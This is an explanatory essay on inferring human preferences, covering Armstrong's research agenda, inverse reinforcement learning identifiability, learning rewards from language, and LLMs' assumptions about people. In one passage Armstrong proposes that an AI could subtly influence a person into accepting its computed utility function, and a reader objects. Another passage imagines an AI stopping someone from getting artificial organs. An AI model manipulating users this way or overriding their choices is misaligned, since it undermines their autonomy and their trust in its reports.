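Armstrong did not think the procedure would discover preferences that already existed. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he argued that a person's preferences are an interpretation other people choose to make, not a fact about that person.

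Armstrong started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. To predict what something will do, an observer can treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. This works better for a chess opponent than for a planet. Armstrong described a related preference stance, in which the observer also allows for irrationality and tries to learn a person's preferences in order to satisfy them. He took the 2018 paper to show that a good stance for predicting behavior need not be a good one for learning preferences.

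People easily confuse predicting what someone will do with knowing what she wants, because they understand each other through empathy. Armstrong suggested that our goals, our sense of what is rational and our ability to predict other people evolved together. Someone who imagines himself in the walker's place gets both an account of what she wants and a fair prediction of what she will do. An AI without this empathy would find human-style explanations more complicated than the assumption that people are fully rational. It could watch all the world's video feeds, predict people perfectly and conclude that they never make mistakes, and in Armstrong's view it "would not be wrong."

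*Ultra-simplified research agenda* concludes that to infer what people want from what they do, an AI needs a human theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and feelings to other people. People use this ability without effort but can't easily explain how, so someone has to build it into the AI deliberately.

A reader called Veedrac, whose earlier comment had prompted the post on stances, thought this went too far. Veedrac reported preferring a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and said that anyone who denied this would be factually wrong. Veedrac compared preferences to temperature. We can measure temperature on many scales, including ones that give hotter objects lower numbers, but some objects are still hotter than others. In the same way, many mathematical models of a person may fit equally well without making that person's preferences a matter of interpretation.

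Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not describe people as having any specific set of preferences. He thought it was enough that people have preferences in a subjective sense, which they can partly define through empathy and self-reflection. Veedrac then asked whether this would still hold for a superintelligent observer who fully understood conscious experience.

The reader's question exposes a gap in Armstrong's argument, because the theorem doesn't show that there is no fact about what a person prefers. If feeling pain and liking things are real states of a person, an observer who understood those states might find out what she likes. But this would not settle cases like the walker's. She likes the taste of doughnuts and also wishes she didn't, and both could be equally real. An AI would still need to know which of them to act on, so that part of Armstrong's position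 still holds.

### Objections to the agenda

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's “Research Agenda v0.9”* is sympathetic to the project but questions its method. Its main objection draws on the history of image recognition. Researchers spent years designing features by hand so that computers could recognize objects in steps people understood, but much larger models with almost no hand-designed features then did better. Armstrong's agenda, with its categories of preference and rules for combining them, looks like another set of hand-designed parts.

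But the post does not conclude that a large model would solve the problem by itself. People describe what they value at a particular level of detail. Someone who says she wants to be healthy is not talking about individual cells or population statistics. A model trained only to predict would tend to use a more detailed description, because the extra detail improves its predictions. The difference may not matter today, but it could matter a great deal with better technology. A person who wanted to be healthy might welcome artificial organs, while an AI that had learned her preference as a description of her present organs would try to stop her from getting them.

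A reader replied that this is the ordinary problem of generalization, which machine learning will have to solve anyway. They suggested that an AI could find all the reasonable ways of extending what it has learned, look for cases where these conflict, and ask people about those cases. For example, an AI that was unsure whether the walker objects to doughnuts or only to feeling ill could ask her about a doughnut that would not make her ill. The post's author answered that people's judgments about unfamiliar situations are unreliable, and that data alone never determines how to generalize beyond it, so information about which generalization is right has to come from somewhere. The 2018 theorem supports the second point, although asking good questions is one way to get that information.

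The post also casts doubt on meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI followed them literally. The walker might sincerely declare that only perfectly consistent preferences should count, and the procedure might then discard most of what she cares about. Armstrong partly guarded against this by ruling out instructions that act directly on the final result, such as "my utility function should be simple," and allowing only those that adjust the weights along the way. He also wanted people to check the result against general requirements before using it.

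Other readers questioned the first steps. One wanted to give weight to positive conscious experiences wherever they occur, but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and did not see how standard machine learning could work this out. Armstrong agreed that it could not yet do so, and said the problem was one of symbol grounding. This is a large concession, because the rest of the procedure depends on knowing what the preferences refer to. Another reader asked what the utility function would take as input, since a real AI would need some description of the world on which to define it.

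Armstrong argued that even a rough version of the procedure would prevent the worst outcomes. For example, people can easily see that ending all human relationships because they sometimes cause pain conflicts with what they want, so a very intelligent AI should see it too. A reader objected that Armstrong had described the procedure as separate from the AI, so the AI's intelligence could not show that the procedure was sound. Armstrong answered that the AI would use its intelligence to approximate an ideal version of the procedure. That helps only if the ideal version is right, because a more intelligent AI would also approximate a bad definition more closely.

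He also expected people to reject a machine's account of what they really want just because it came from a machine. He suggested involving the person in building the utility function, and added that the AI might subtly influence her to accept the result if everyone were confident it was safe. A reader replied that a person who discovered this influence would trust the AI less. Influencing her also fits badly with the rest of the agenda, which takes steps to stop the AI from influencing the preferences it is trying to learn.

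### What brain data could add

The agenda would be easier to carry out if an observer could see partial preferences directly. Armstrong imagined that much better brain scanning might one day make this possible. In the meantime, he thought that psychology could provide indirect evidence, and that what people say is a good guide when they have no reason to lie.

But researchers using brain data would first have to decide what to look for. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, starts from the idea that AI agents should learn and promote human values, and points out that people value things in several ways. They have various kinds of desires and preferences, and if they learn by reinforcement, as many machine learning systems do, their brains also have a reward function. Butlin asks which of these an AI should learn, and assesses the reward function as a candidate.

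The brain's reward function is whatever makes pain bad and food good when one is hungry. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* locates it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, both below the cortex. According to the post, almost nobody working between neuroscience and AI studies it. Researchers concentrate instead on how rewards change what the rest of the brain learns, so anyone who chose the reward function as the target would find little existing work to use.

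It is also doubtful that this is the right target. Heroin would strongly activate the reward system of someone who has never tried it, but it would be odd to say that she therefore prefers heroin. A scan of the walker at the shop door might show a strong reward response to the smell of doughnuts, along with activity elsewhere that corresponds to her plan to eat at the café. An observer would send her into the shop if he took the reward response as her preference, and to the café if he took the plan. The scan could show how strong each signal was, and perhaps what each one referred to, but not which signal to treat as what she wants, just as reading Alice's program would not help someone who didn't know what its variables meant.

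Brain data would still be useful to anyone who has already chosen a definition. It could distinguish the two versions of Alice, or show that a doughnut lover's wish to eat sensibly is much weaker than she claims. It could also reveal some of the mistakes people make about themselves.

### Extending concepts to new situations

The rest of the calculation could not settle how Armstrong's robot should handle the purple cubes it came across after sorting blue eggs and red cubes for a while. The robot could ignore them, treat them as red cubes that count for less, or put them in a separate bin between the other two. All three rules give the same result for every object the robot had sorted before then. A purple object with twenty flat faces was even harder to classify. This robot put it with the cubes because it had sharp edges, but a robot that paid more attention to overall shape might have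 put it with the eggs.

Armstrong's later work concentrated on this problem, which he called concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI alignment podcast AXRP, explains it as extending an AI's concepts sensibly to new situations. One example is the concept of mass, which physicists had to extend when they learned that the world follows special relativity. Another is an AI that has learned to recognize hot dogs and then sees a picture of a new combination of sausage and bread. The interview covers when such an extension is possible and whether there is only one right way to make it.

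The change of subject made the task more manageable, since researchers can study how a system extends the concept of a hot dog without first finding the preferences in a human brain. It also introduced a difficulty that no record of past choices can remove. If the doughnut shop starts to sell a doughnut that tastes the same but never makes the walker ill, it is unclear whether her wish not to want doughnuts applies to it. She formed that wish when every doughnut made her ill, so she could have wanted to avoid doughnuts or to avoid feeling bad. Both readings have always led to the same advice, but they lead to different advice about the new doughnut.

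Armstrong had suggested in his agenda how to handle such cases. He noted that people who prefer "natural" products usually associate the word with health, tradition and a lack of pollution, and these ideas still make sense in places where "natural" does not. An AI could therefore follow the associations. If the walker connects doughnuts mainly with afternoons of feeling ill, it would conclude that she has no objection to the new one, but if she connects them mainly with breaking her own plans, it would conclude that the wish still applies.

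## Using what people say as evidence

Asking people what they want does not by itself get around the 2018 theorem, because speech is also behavior. An observer without a brain scanner learns that the walker wishes she didn't want doughnuts mainly because she says so, but a full description of her behavior already includes every answer she would give to every question. A planner that ignores her preferences can produce what she says as well as what she eats. Her negated twin, who wants to feel ill and always picks the option she values least, would also say "I'd rather not feel ill," because saying so works against her aims.

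Words therefore help only if the listener assumes something about how they relate to preferences. One such assumption came up in the comments under Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about learning a complete account of human values that a powerful AI could safely maximize. A reader suggested that the AI first learn how a person wants to live while she works out her values, perhaps with time to think and people to talk to. It would then learn the full account only from the lives she would choose.

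Shah replied that this plan uses only a very small part of the person's policy and contains a model of her mistakes, in which anything she does could be mistaken except what she says about how she wants her life to go. He thought this model was better than most and could work, but might also be wrong. For example, people say they want freedom from manipulation, but they might be better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about.

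The reader agreed with the criticism and added that they were almost certainly mistaken about how they wanted their own life to go. Shah answered that an AI relying on this assumption would not find the person's true values, but might come close enough for a great future. This defense is reasonable if the errors are small, but nobody in the exchange had a way to measure them.

Another reader identified with the goals he had thought through much more than with the wishes for comfort and esteem that an observer would infer from his behavior, so he gave more weight to what people say than to what they do. Shah thought even carefully considered goals depend on which arguments a person happens to hear. The reader accepted this, but hoped the order of the arguments would rarely change what mattered most to him.

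### Sentences as choices

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed a single formula for speech and the other ways people reveal what they want. It treats each act as a choice from a set of options, though the observer often has to guess what the options were. The formula also includes a "grounding", which links each option to something a robot could do.

| What the walker does | Options she is assumed to have had | What her choice stands for |
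|---|---|---|
| Walks to lunch herself | Every path she could have taken | That path |
| Picks one of two routes on a screen | The two routes | The route she picked |
| Pushes the guide to one side | Every push she could have given | The guide's path, bent to pass through the new point |
| Switches the guide off | Switching it off or leaving it on | The guide standing still from then on |
| Says "take me to the café" | Every instruction she might have given | All the paths that fit the instruction, each equally likely |

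If c is the option she chose, C the set of options, r her reward function and ψ(c) the paths that c stands for, the probability of her choice is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β × E[r(ψ(c′))])

E is the average reward over the paths, and the sum covers every option c′ in C. This is the same noisy rationality model, applied to what people say and how they push as well as where they walk. When a person chooses between two routes on a screen, it becomes the comparison formula that companies use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training of chatbots on human judgments.

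Because the formula includes the options a person passed over, the robot can learn from what she did not say. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have told it to. Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic reasoning.

What people say can mislead when they don't foresee the results of their words. Suppose the walker can say "take me to the café," which fits both the short street past the doughnut shop and the long street that avoids it, or she can name the long street. In practice, she ends up with a doughnut on the short street and a café meal on the long one, and these outcomes are worth 1 and 9 to her in total. The vague sentence is then worth 5 on average. At β = 1, the formula makes her about 55 times more likely to name the long street than to say the vague sentence. If she says only "take me to the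 café," the guide concludes that she doesn't care which street she takes, but she just hasn't foreseen the temptation.

Jeon and colleagues warned that an observer may guess the set of options wrongly and so learn less. They added that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### When words and actions disagree

On Monday the walker tells her guide "take me to the café," but she leaves the guide at the doughnut shop and goes in for a doughnut. The observer considers the same two hypotheses as before, that she values the café more by 1 or the doughnut shop more by 1. Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, and each kind of evidence can have its own β. In effect, β now measures how far the observer trusts her words or her actions.

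| β for her words | β for her actions | Odds after one day | Odds after ten such days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Even | Even |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 for the café | 22,000 to 1 for the café |
| 1 | 2 | 2.7 to 1 for doughnuts | 22,000 to 1 for doughnuts |

Shah's reader, who trusted what people say about their lives, would choose the second row, and an economist who trusts purchases would choose the third. After ten days each would be almost certain, but neither would have learned from the walker which row to choose.

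The observer could try to learn the two values of β from her record. If she prefers the café, the best fit is that her words are perfectly reliable and her actions are coin flips, which gives ten doughnut choices a probability of 1 in 1,024. If she prefers doughnuts, the best fit is that her actions are perfectly reliable and her words are coin flips, which gives ten requests for the café the same probability. The observer could break this tie by measuring how reliable her words are in tasks where her reward is already known, but this brings back the problem of who supplies the known rewards.

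### Experiments on learning from speech

Two experiments tested how much a machine can learn from ordinary sentences. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) paired 208 people to play a ten-round game. In each round, one player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect colored shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The other, the teacher, could see what each shape was worth and sent chat messages afterward.

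Teachers rarely gave commands. Messages that praised or criticized what the learner had done appeared in 63 percent of rounds, descriptions such as "I think Yellow is bad" in 34 percent, and instructions about what the learner should have done in only 6 percent. The researchers' method works out how positive a message is and which features it concerns, then looks for rewards that explain the two:

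sentiment = (features mentioned) · (rewards of those features) + noise

"I think Yellow is bad" scored −16, so it is evidence that yellow shapes are worth very little. "Good job" is evidence about everything the learner had just collected.

Sumers and colleagues built three artificial learners and paired them with 148 new teachers. The literal learner used only the sentiment in the words. The pragmatic learner also assumed that a bare mention, such as "pink circles," was praise and that features the teacher left out were not worth collecting. The third learner was a neural network trained on the earlier games. The literal learner earned 34.7 percent of the maximum score, the network 35.0 percent and the pragmatic learner 42.8 percent. Human learners had earned 44.3 percent, helped somewhat by seeing their score. The pragmatic learner's two assumptions therefore closed most of the gap between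 the literal learner and people.

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, asked whether a sentence tells a listener more than the action it requests. Someone who says "the JetBlue flight" has identified a flight, but she has also chosen to mention the airline and not the price. They modeled a speaker who does some of each:

P(sentence | reward) = α × P(sentence picks out the best flight) + (1 − α) × P(sentence describes the reward)

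Researchers collected 2,568 messages from 813 games in which one player had to get another to book the best flight for her from three options. They randomly assigned her preferences over eight features, such as carrier and price. They then tested how often each model's inferred preferences picked the best flight from 1,000 new sets of three, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. A model that learned only from the flights people asked for was right 52.8 percent of the time, and one that learned only from how people described their preferences was right 57.8 percent of the time. The combined model, with α set to one half, was right 59.1 percent of the time.

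Descriptions helped most in the early rounds, since people tended to mention the features they cared about most. In later rounds the flights became more useful, because people kept mentioning the same features while each flight gave some information about all eight. But it was often unclear whether a sentence described a preference or only identified a flight. "I like the cheap jetblue flight" may mean that the person likes JetBlue, or it may only indicate which flight they want. A model that always used the better of the two readings would have reached 62.9 percent.

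The results are modest and come from favorable conditions. Lin and colleagues tested on the 91 games in which the players had communicated best. More importantly, players in both experiments knew what they were supposed to want and earned more if the listener understood. The experiments therefore show that a machine can decode preferences from speech when the speaker knows them and tries to convey them. Neither experiment included anyone like the walker, who sincerely asks for one thing and then does another.

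### Language models as a source of shared assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about each other that they did not learn from behavior alone. Large language models learn from a huge amount of text in which people explain, excuse and criticize one another, so they may have absorbed those assumptions. This would be consistent with the theorem, because it would amount to a normative assumption that people's explanations of each other are mostly right.

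Robotics researchers already use language models in this way. *QuickLAP* (2025) calls it "not feasible" to write down directly how people produce free-form sentences from hidden preferences. Instead, it uses a language model to judge which features of a situation a sentence concerns and how their importance should change, and it relies more on the person's physical corrections when the language model is unsure. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to propose what an agent might prefer and how it would then be likely to act. The method compares these predictions with the agent's choices among restaurants, some of which are closed. Evans and colleagues had to write their hypotheses by hand, whereas a language model might suggest explanations that a researcher would not have thought of.

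Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had language models interview people about what they wanted, for instance in recommendations or in moral questions. The models asked open questions or made up borderline cases for them to judge. People's answers often helped a model predict their decisions about new cases better than instructions they wrote or examples they labeled. That test suits a recommendation service, but it counts each person's later judgments as correct. Participants also said that the questions raised considerations they had not thought of, which is useful but makes it harder to tell whether an interview finds preferences or creates them.

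The models' assumptions about people may be inaccurate. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared several models, including GPT-4o, with a large dataset of human decisions. The models' simulations and predictions of people's choices were closer to expected value theory, in which people choose whatever pays most on average, than to what people did. But when asked to infer something about a person from her decision, the models made inferences that were highly correlated with people's, because people also tend to assume that others are rational. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models had learned how people expect each other to behave.

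This partly helps with the problem the theorem raises, but the models seem to have learned the errors in these expectations too. For example, someone who expects people to be rational would take the walker's ten doughnuts as a sign that she likes doughnuts.

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found a cruder error. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, both older models, about two currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana. People had chosen, for example, 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas and 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone would take the larger sum, so these choices show only that people don't value a Tana much more than a Tenit. GPT-4o nevertheless inferred in every run that people preferred Tenits. The prompt made this mistake easier by also stating that people tend to treat the two currencies differently.

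The same researchers tested whether a model distinguishes a preference from a mistake when someone has already labeled the mistake. They gave GPT-4o the abstract of a paper that describes loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, as a bias. GPT-4o then copied the bias, giving losses about 80 percent more weight than gains in its own choices, compared with about 10 percent without the abstract. It may have done so simply because the researchers had instructed it to answer using only the text provided.

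Newer models may do better, but the evidence so far is indirect. In a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger or more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, and often more rational answers in tasks about beliefs. These tasks measure how the models themselves choose rather than how well they understand people. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) tests understanding more directly, by having a language model learn a simulated person's attitude to risk from her choices and then advise her on new ones. The model learned reliably for some kinds of people and persistently failed for others.

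Speakers also differ in how reliably a listener can infer their meaning from context. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models followed instructions from two speakers who differed in this way. All the models identified which speaker was easier to follow, but they wrongly attributed the difference to the other speaker leaving out information. A guide that made this error with the walker would keep asking her for more detail about the café.

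Assumptions also differ between models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open-weight reward models, which are trained on human judgments to predict how good people would find an answer. The models' values differed depending on which language model the developers had started from, including in the weight placed on agency (roughly, personal achievement) and communion (roughly, getting along with others). A developer who picks a base model for its performance therefore also picks some assumptions about what people value, probably without examining them.

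### Asking when the evidence runs out

A system that isn't sure what someone wants can ask her, provided it can tell when asking is worthwhile. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested this ability with puzzles such as scheduling a meeting or choosing an apartment for a group. Some puzzles left out one comparison between two options, so that two complete rankings were possible. The model should ask about the missing comparison unless some choice was best under both rankings, in which case it should make that choice without asking. Similarly, a guide that doesn't know whether the walker prefers the café or the doughnut shop should ask her, unless one of them is closed.

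OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response on 92.57 percent of 4,320 puzzles, some of which had an unclear group goal or impossible requirements. It made 303 of its 321 errors on puzzles where it should simply have acted. Claude Sonnet 5 made 468 of its 551 errors on such puzzles. These models recognize missing information well but often overestimate how much it matters.

Their judgment also depended on the wording of the request. A further test used 540 pairs of similar puzzles, and only one puzzle in each pair required a question or a change to the requirements. Astra got both right in 76.67 percent of pairs, and in 98.33 percent when the researchers spelled out what the answer had to contain.

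In these puzzles, the possible rankings are given, and the answer to a question shows which one is right. But the walker would tell her guide "the café" at the start of the street and "a doughnut" at the shop door. Asking her again would produce another answer without showing which answer to act on.

### Written principles

AI companies have also tried stating such judgments in writing. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, introduced the method in *Constitutional AI*, using a short list of principles they called a constitution. In the first stage, a language model answers a request, criticizes its answer in light of one of the principles and rewrites it, and the researchers train it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model compares pairs of answers according to a principle, and the researchers train it further on these comparisons, which replace human judgments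 about which answers are harmful. People still judged which answers were helpful.

The documents have since grown longer and rely more on the model's judgment. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. It asks Claude to consider a person's immediate desires, deeper goals and well-being, and it accepts reliance on Claude that the person would endorse on reflection. In its Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, OpenAI directs its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording.

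"Would endorse on reflection" is a normative assumption of the kind the theorem shows is necessary. It gives more weight to what the walker thinks of her lunch at a calm moment than to what she thinks at the shop door, much as Armstrong let meta-preferences adjust the weight of a craving. The company wrote this principle, and if it is wrong, the error reaches everyone who uses the model. But because the principle is published, people can criticize it, unlike the assumptions hidden in a base model.

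Writing the principle down does not determine how a model will apply it. The model has to infer what the walker would endorse on reflection, using only her own words and what it has learned about people in general. If it assumes people are rational, it may conclude that she has already reflected and chosen the doughnut. Two companies could adopt the same written principle and get different behavior because their base models interpret it differently.

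### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for the field. They reject three assumptions of what they call the "preferentist" approach: that preferences represent human values adequately, that rational people maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, and that AI systems should be aligned with those preferences. Much of their argument bears directly on inferring a reward function.

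One objection is that preferences leave out the content of values. A ranking of the café above the doughnut shop doesn't record whether the walker cares about her health, keeping her word to herself, or the company at the café, though these would lead to different advice if the café closed. Another is that some values may have no common scale. A reward function has to assign the pleasure of a doughnut and the worth of keeping a resolution numbers that can be added together, but a person may have no such exchange rate. In that case no data, spoken or observed, would reveal the correct reward function, because there isn't one. Other objections are that rational agents need not maximize expected utility, and that expected utility theory does not say which preferences are acceptable to act on.

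They propose aligning an AI system with standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having the people it affects negotiate those standards. The walker's guide would then not need a theory of what the walker truly wants. A human guide does the job well by taking a customer to the café she asked for and waiting if she stops on the way.

The 2018 theorem matters much less here, because it concerns inferring a reward function and the guide no longer needs one. But a standard still has to cover the cases that made the inference difficult. For example, the guide's customers would have to agree on whether it should remind someone of her plans when she stops at a doughnut shop. They would settle this by talking, so their agreement depends on how far each of them speaks for her own interests. The walker might argue for the reminder at the start of the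 street and against it at the shop door. Agreeing on a rule in advance favors her view at the start of the street, which is again a judgment about when people know best what they want.

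## Settling for partial conclusions about preferences

Economists who wanted to judge policies by what people choose faced a similar problem before machine learning researchers did, because people's choices often contradict each other. Some responded by keeping only the rankings that no choice contradicted, instead of adding assumptions until the evidence pointed to a single set of preferences.

### Rankings that no choice contradicts

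B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a choice by the set of options X and the circumstances d, such as when the person chooses or how someone presents the options. C(X, d) is what she chooses. They rank x above y on one condition:

y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in which X contains both x and y

In other words, she never chooses y when she could have had x, whatever the circumstances.

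Suppose the walker always takes the option with the higher discounted value, and that she can also go without lunch, which is worth 0, or eat a doughnut that tastes the same but never makes her ill.

| Options | Values at the start of the walk | Values at the shop door | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café and ordinary doughnut | 3 and 2 | 4.5 and 5.5 | None |
| Ordinary doughnut and no lunch | 2 and 0 | 5.5 and 0 | Doughnut above no lunch |
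| Harmless doughnut and café | 5 and 3 | 10 and 4.5 | Harmless doughnut above café |

The criterion doesn't rank the café against the ordinary doughnut, because her choice depends on where she is. It still implies that a guide should not let her skip lunch, and should offer her the harmless doughnut if the shop sells it, even if she says she wishes she did not want doughnuts. Bernheim and Rangel proved that, under mild conditions, these rankings never form a cycle, so among finitely many options there is always one that no other outranks.

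The criterion assumes that a choice people make in all circumstances is not a mistake, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If the walker in fact always picked what she values least, every ranking in the table would be backwards. Bernheim and Rangel don't face this objection directly, because they treat choice itself as the standard of welfare and don't claim to uncover a reward function behind it.

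Taken literally, the criterion also allows a single absent-minded purchase to remove a ranking, and no later choice can restore it. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allowed economists to exclude some choices when other evidence, for example from psychology, indicates that the person misunderstood her options. If they exclude the walker's choices at the shop door, the café outranks the doughnut, but excluding her advance orders instead reverses the ranking.

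Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, argued that economists should model mistakes explicitly and infer both mistakes and preferences from behavior. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads five times, and a gambler chooses a bet that pays $9 if the next toss is tails over one that pays $10 if it is heads, because he thinks tails is due. If he cares only about money, his choice reveals a false belief, and he would be better off with the other bet. Economists cannot conclude this unless they are willing to say what counts as a mistake.

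Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, considered a person who shows different rankings in different circumstances. They assumed that some mental process, such as taking the first option that is good enough, distorts a single underlying ranking, and asked which underlying rankings could have produced the ones she shows. This approach can yield conclusions where Bernheim and Rangel's criterion yields none, but those conclusions are only as reliable as the description of the process.

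### Which reward functions fit

IRL researchers who study partial identifiability ask much the same question. They assume a model of how a person acts on her preferences, then look for every reward function that fits her behavior instead of choosing one.

Suppose an observer knows how the walker discounts and that her choices are noisy with β = 1. He sees her order from the café 73 percent of the time at the start of the street, and buy a doughnut 73 percent of the time at the shop door. Each figure corresponds to a gap of 1 between the discounted values. If c is the value of the café meal, d the value of the doughnut and i the cost of the illness, then

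c/3 − (d/2 − i/3) = 1

(d − i/2) − c/2 = 1

These equations give d = 10 and c + i = 18. The true values fit, with the café and the illness both at 9, but so does a café worth 17 with an illness costing 1, or a café worth 1 with an illness costing 17. The observer cannot tell these apart, but in all of them the café is worth 8 more than the doughnut after subtracting the cost of the illness. A guide who only has to choose between the two shops can therefore ignore the difference. The difference matters if the guide could also take her home for a lunch worth 5, because the lunch would be better than a café worth 1 and worse than a café worth 9.

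Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out these sets for the field's three standard models: perfect optimality, noisy rationality and causal entropy maximization. The last of these assumes that a person earns reward and also gains something from keeping her actions varied:

E[Σ γᵗ (reward at step t + α × entropy of her choice at step t)]

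Entropy measures how unpredictable her choice is, and α sets how much that counts. The model suits people who avoid plans that a single slip would ruin. For example, someone might take a direct train even though a route with a tight connection is slightly faster.

All three models use exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same factor γ for each step of delay. Under noisy rationality and under causal entropy maximization, two reward functions lead to the same behavior exactly when one can be turned into the other by two kinds of change. One moves reward from one time to another. It is called potential shaping, and for any function Φ that gives each state a number, it replaces R with

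R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. If γ is 0.9, for example, raising the reward for eating a doughnut by 9 and lowering the reward one step later by 10 changes nothing, because the 10 is worth 9 when she decides.

The other kind of change moves reward between the possible results of a chance event. Suppose the shop sells a surprise bag that is equally likely to contain a doughnut or a sandwich, and someone's behavior shows that the bag is worth 1 to her. The doughnut might be worth 11 and the sandwich −9, or the reverse.

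Neither kind of change affects how a reward function ranks policies. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if one can be turned into the other by these changes and by multiplying every reward by a positive number. So if a person is noisily rational, unlimited observation of her behavior reveals her complete ranking of policies, even though her exact reward function remains ambiguous.

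Perfectly optimal behavior leaves more about a person's preferences undetermined. Someone who never makes a mistake reveals which policies are best for her but, except in the most trivial environments, not how she ranks the others. A guide who cannot carry out the best plan would not know which of the remaining plans she would prefer. This generalizes a finding by Chan and colleagues, who learned less from rational behavior than from noisy behavior.

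Even under noisy rationality, the ambiguity is harmless only while the discount factor and the effects of actions stay the same. Suppose one of the walker's neighbors discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 and buys a doughnut 73 percent of the time when the alternative is worth 0. With β = 1, the value of the doughnut minus 0.9 times the harm of the illness must equal 1, and all the rewards in this table satisfy that equation.

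| Doughnut | Cost of illness one step later | Value of buying at γ = 0.9 | Value of buying at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 110 | 1 | −4.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,110 | 1 | −54.5 |

If a machine plans for her with γ = 0.95, perhaps because she has asked it to give more weight to her future, it should buy the doughnut under two of these rewards and not under two others. The same problem arises with the surprise bag. If the shop changes the odds to 60 percent doughnuts, the bag is worth 3 to someone who likes doughnuts and −1 to someone who likes sandwiches. Skalse and Abate proved that this can happen after any change to the effects of actions, however small. It can also happen after any change to the discount factor, as long as the person's actions make some difference to what happens next. This is a serious limit, because one of the main reasons to infer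 a reward instead of copying behavior is to carry a goal into new surroundings.

### Wrong models that predict well

So far, the observer has had the right model of the person. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 essay by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, describes what can happen when the model is wrong. Evans had earlier worked on the model of temptation that the walker illustrates. They thought IRL was a promising way for machines to learn human values, but worried that a model could predict behavior well and still contain errors that went unnoticed.

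An algorithm that infers preferences from behavior can be wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the algorithm assumes she knew this, it infers that she wanted something else, such as a walk. It can also be wrong about what counts as an action. If a pilot in a video hits an attacker by reflex, and the algorithm labels the blow as a deliberate action, it treats the reflex as an expression of the pilot's values. The algorithm cannot correct this from the video, which does not show what went on in the pilot's mind.

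Steinhardt and Evans also simulated an observer watching Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. An observer who assumed that she was optimal apart from random noise was very confident, after six days of waiting, that she did not care about the task. When she finished it on the ninth day, this observer attributed the whole record to noise and returned to roughly its original estimate of how much she cared. An observer who allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she did not care.

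Long plans make such errors harder to detect. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal but the wrong timing for two days off predicts 98, so choosing the model that predicts better would mean choosing the one that is wrong about what she wants.

They considered the reply that finer detail would expose the bad model, since people study for an exam differently from how they read for pleasure. They found this reasonable but noted that in language processing, simple models that ignored grammar had predicted the next word better than models built on it. They suggested giving extra weight to predictions closely tied to the goal, such as what she does on day 100. But that requires knowing which days matter, which is part of what the observer is trying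 to learn.

In a note on a repost of the essay, Rohin Shah observed that some of these difficulties, such as having only short records of many people, would disappear if the observer knew someone's whole policy. The closed café might be another such difficulty, since her whole policy includes what she does when someone tells her that it is closed. Skalse and Abate later studied the errors that remain even when the observer knows the whole policy.

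### Errors that a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate gave the problem an exact form in their 2023 paper. Their term for a planner is a behavioral model. The observer assumes the model f, but the person really acts according to g. If her true reward is R*, the observer infers a reward R′ for which his model predicts the behavior he sees:

f(R′) = g(R*)

The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every such R′ is equivalent to the true reward R*. The definition also requires that f gives the right answer when it is correct, and that g never produces behavior that f rules out. The weaker of two standards of equivalence requires only that R′ and R* have the same best policies, while the stronger requires that they rank all policies in the same order.

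| Assumed model | Errors that still leave the best policies right | Errors that still leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
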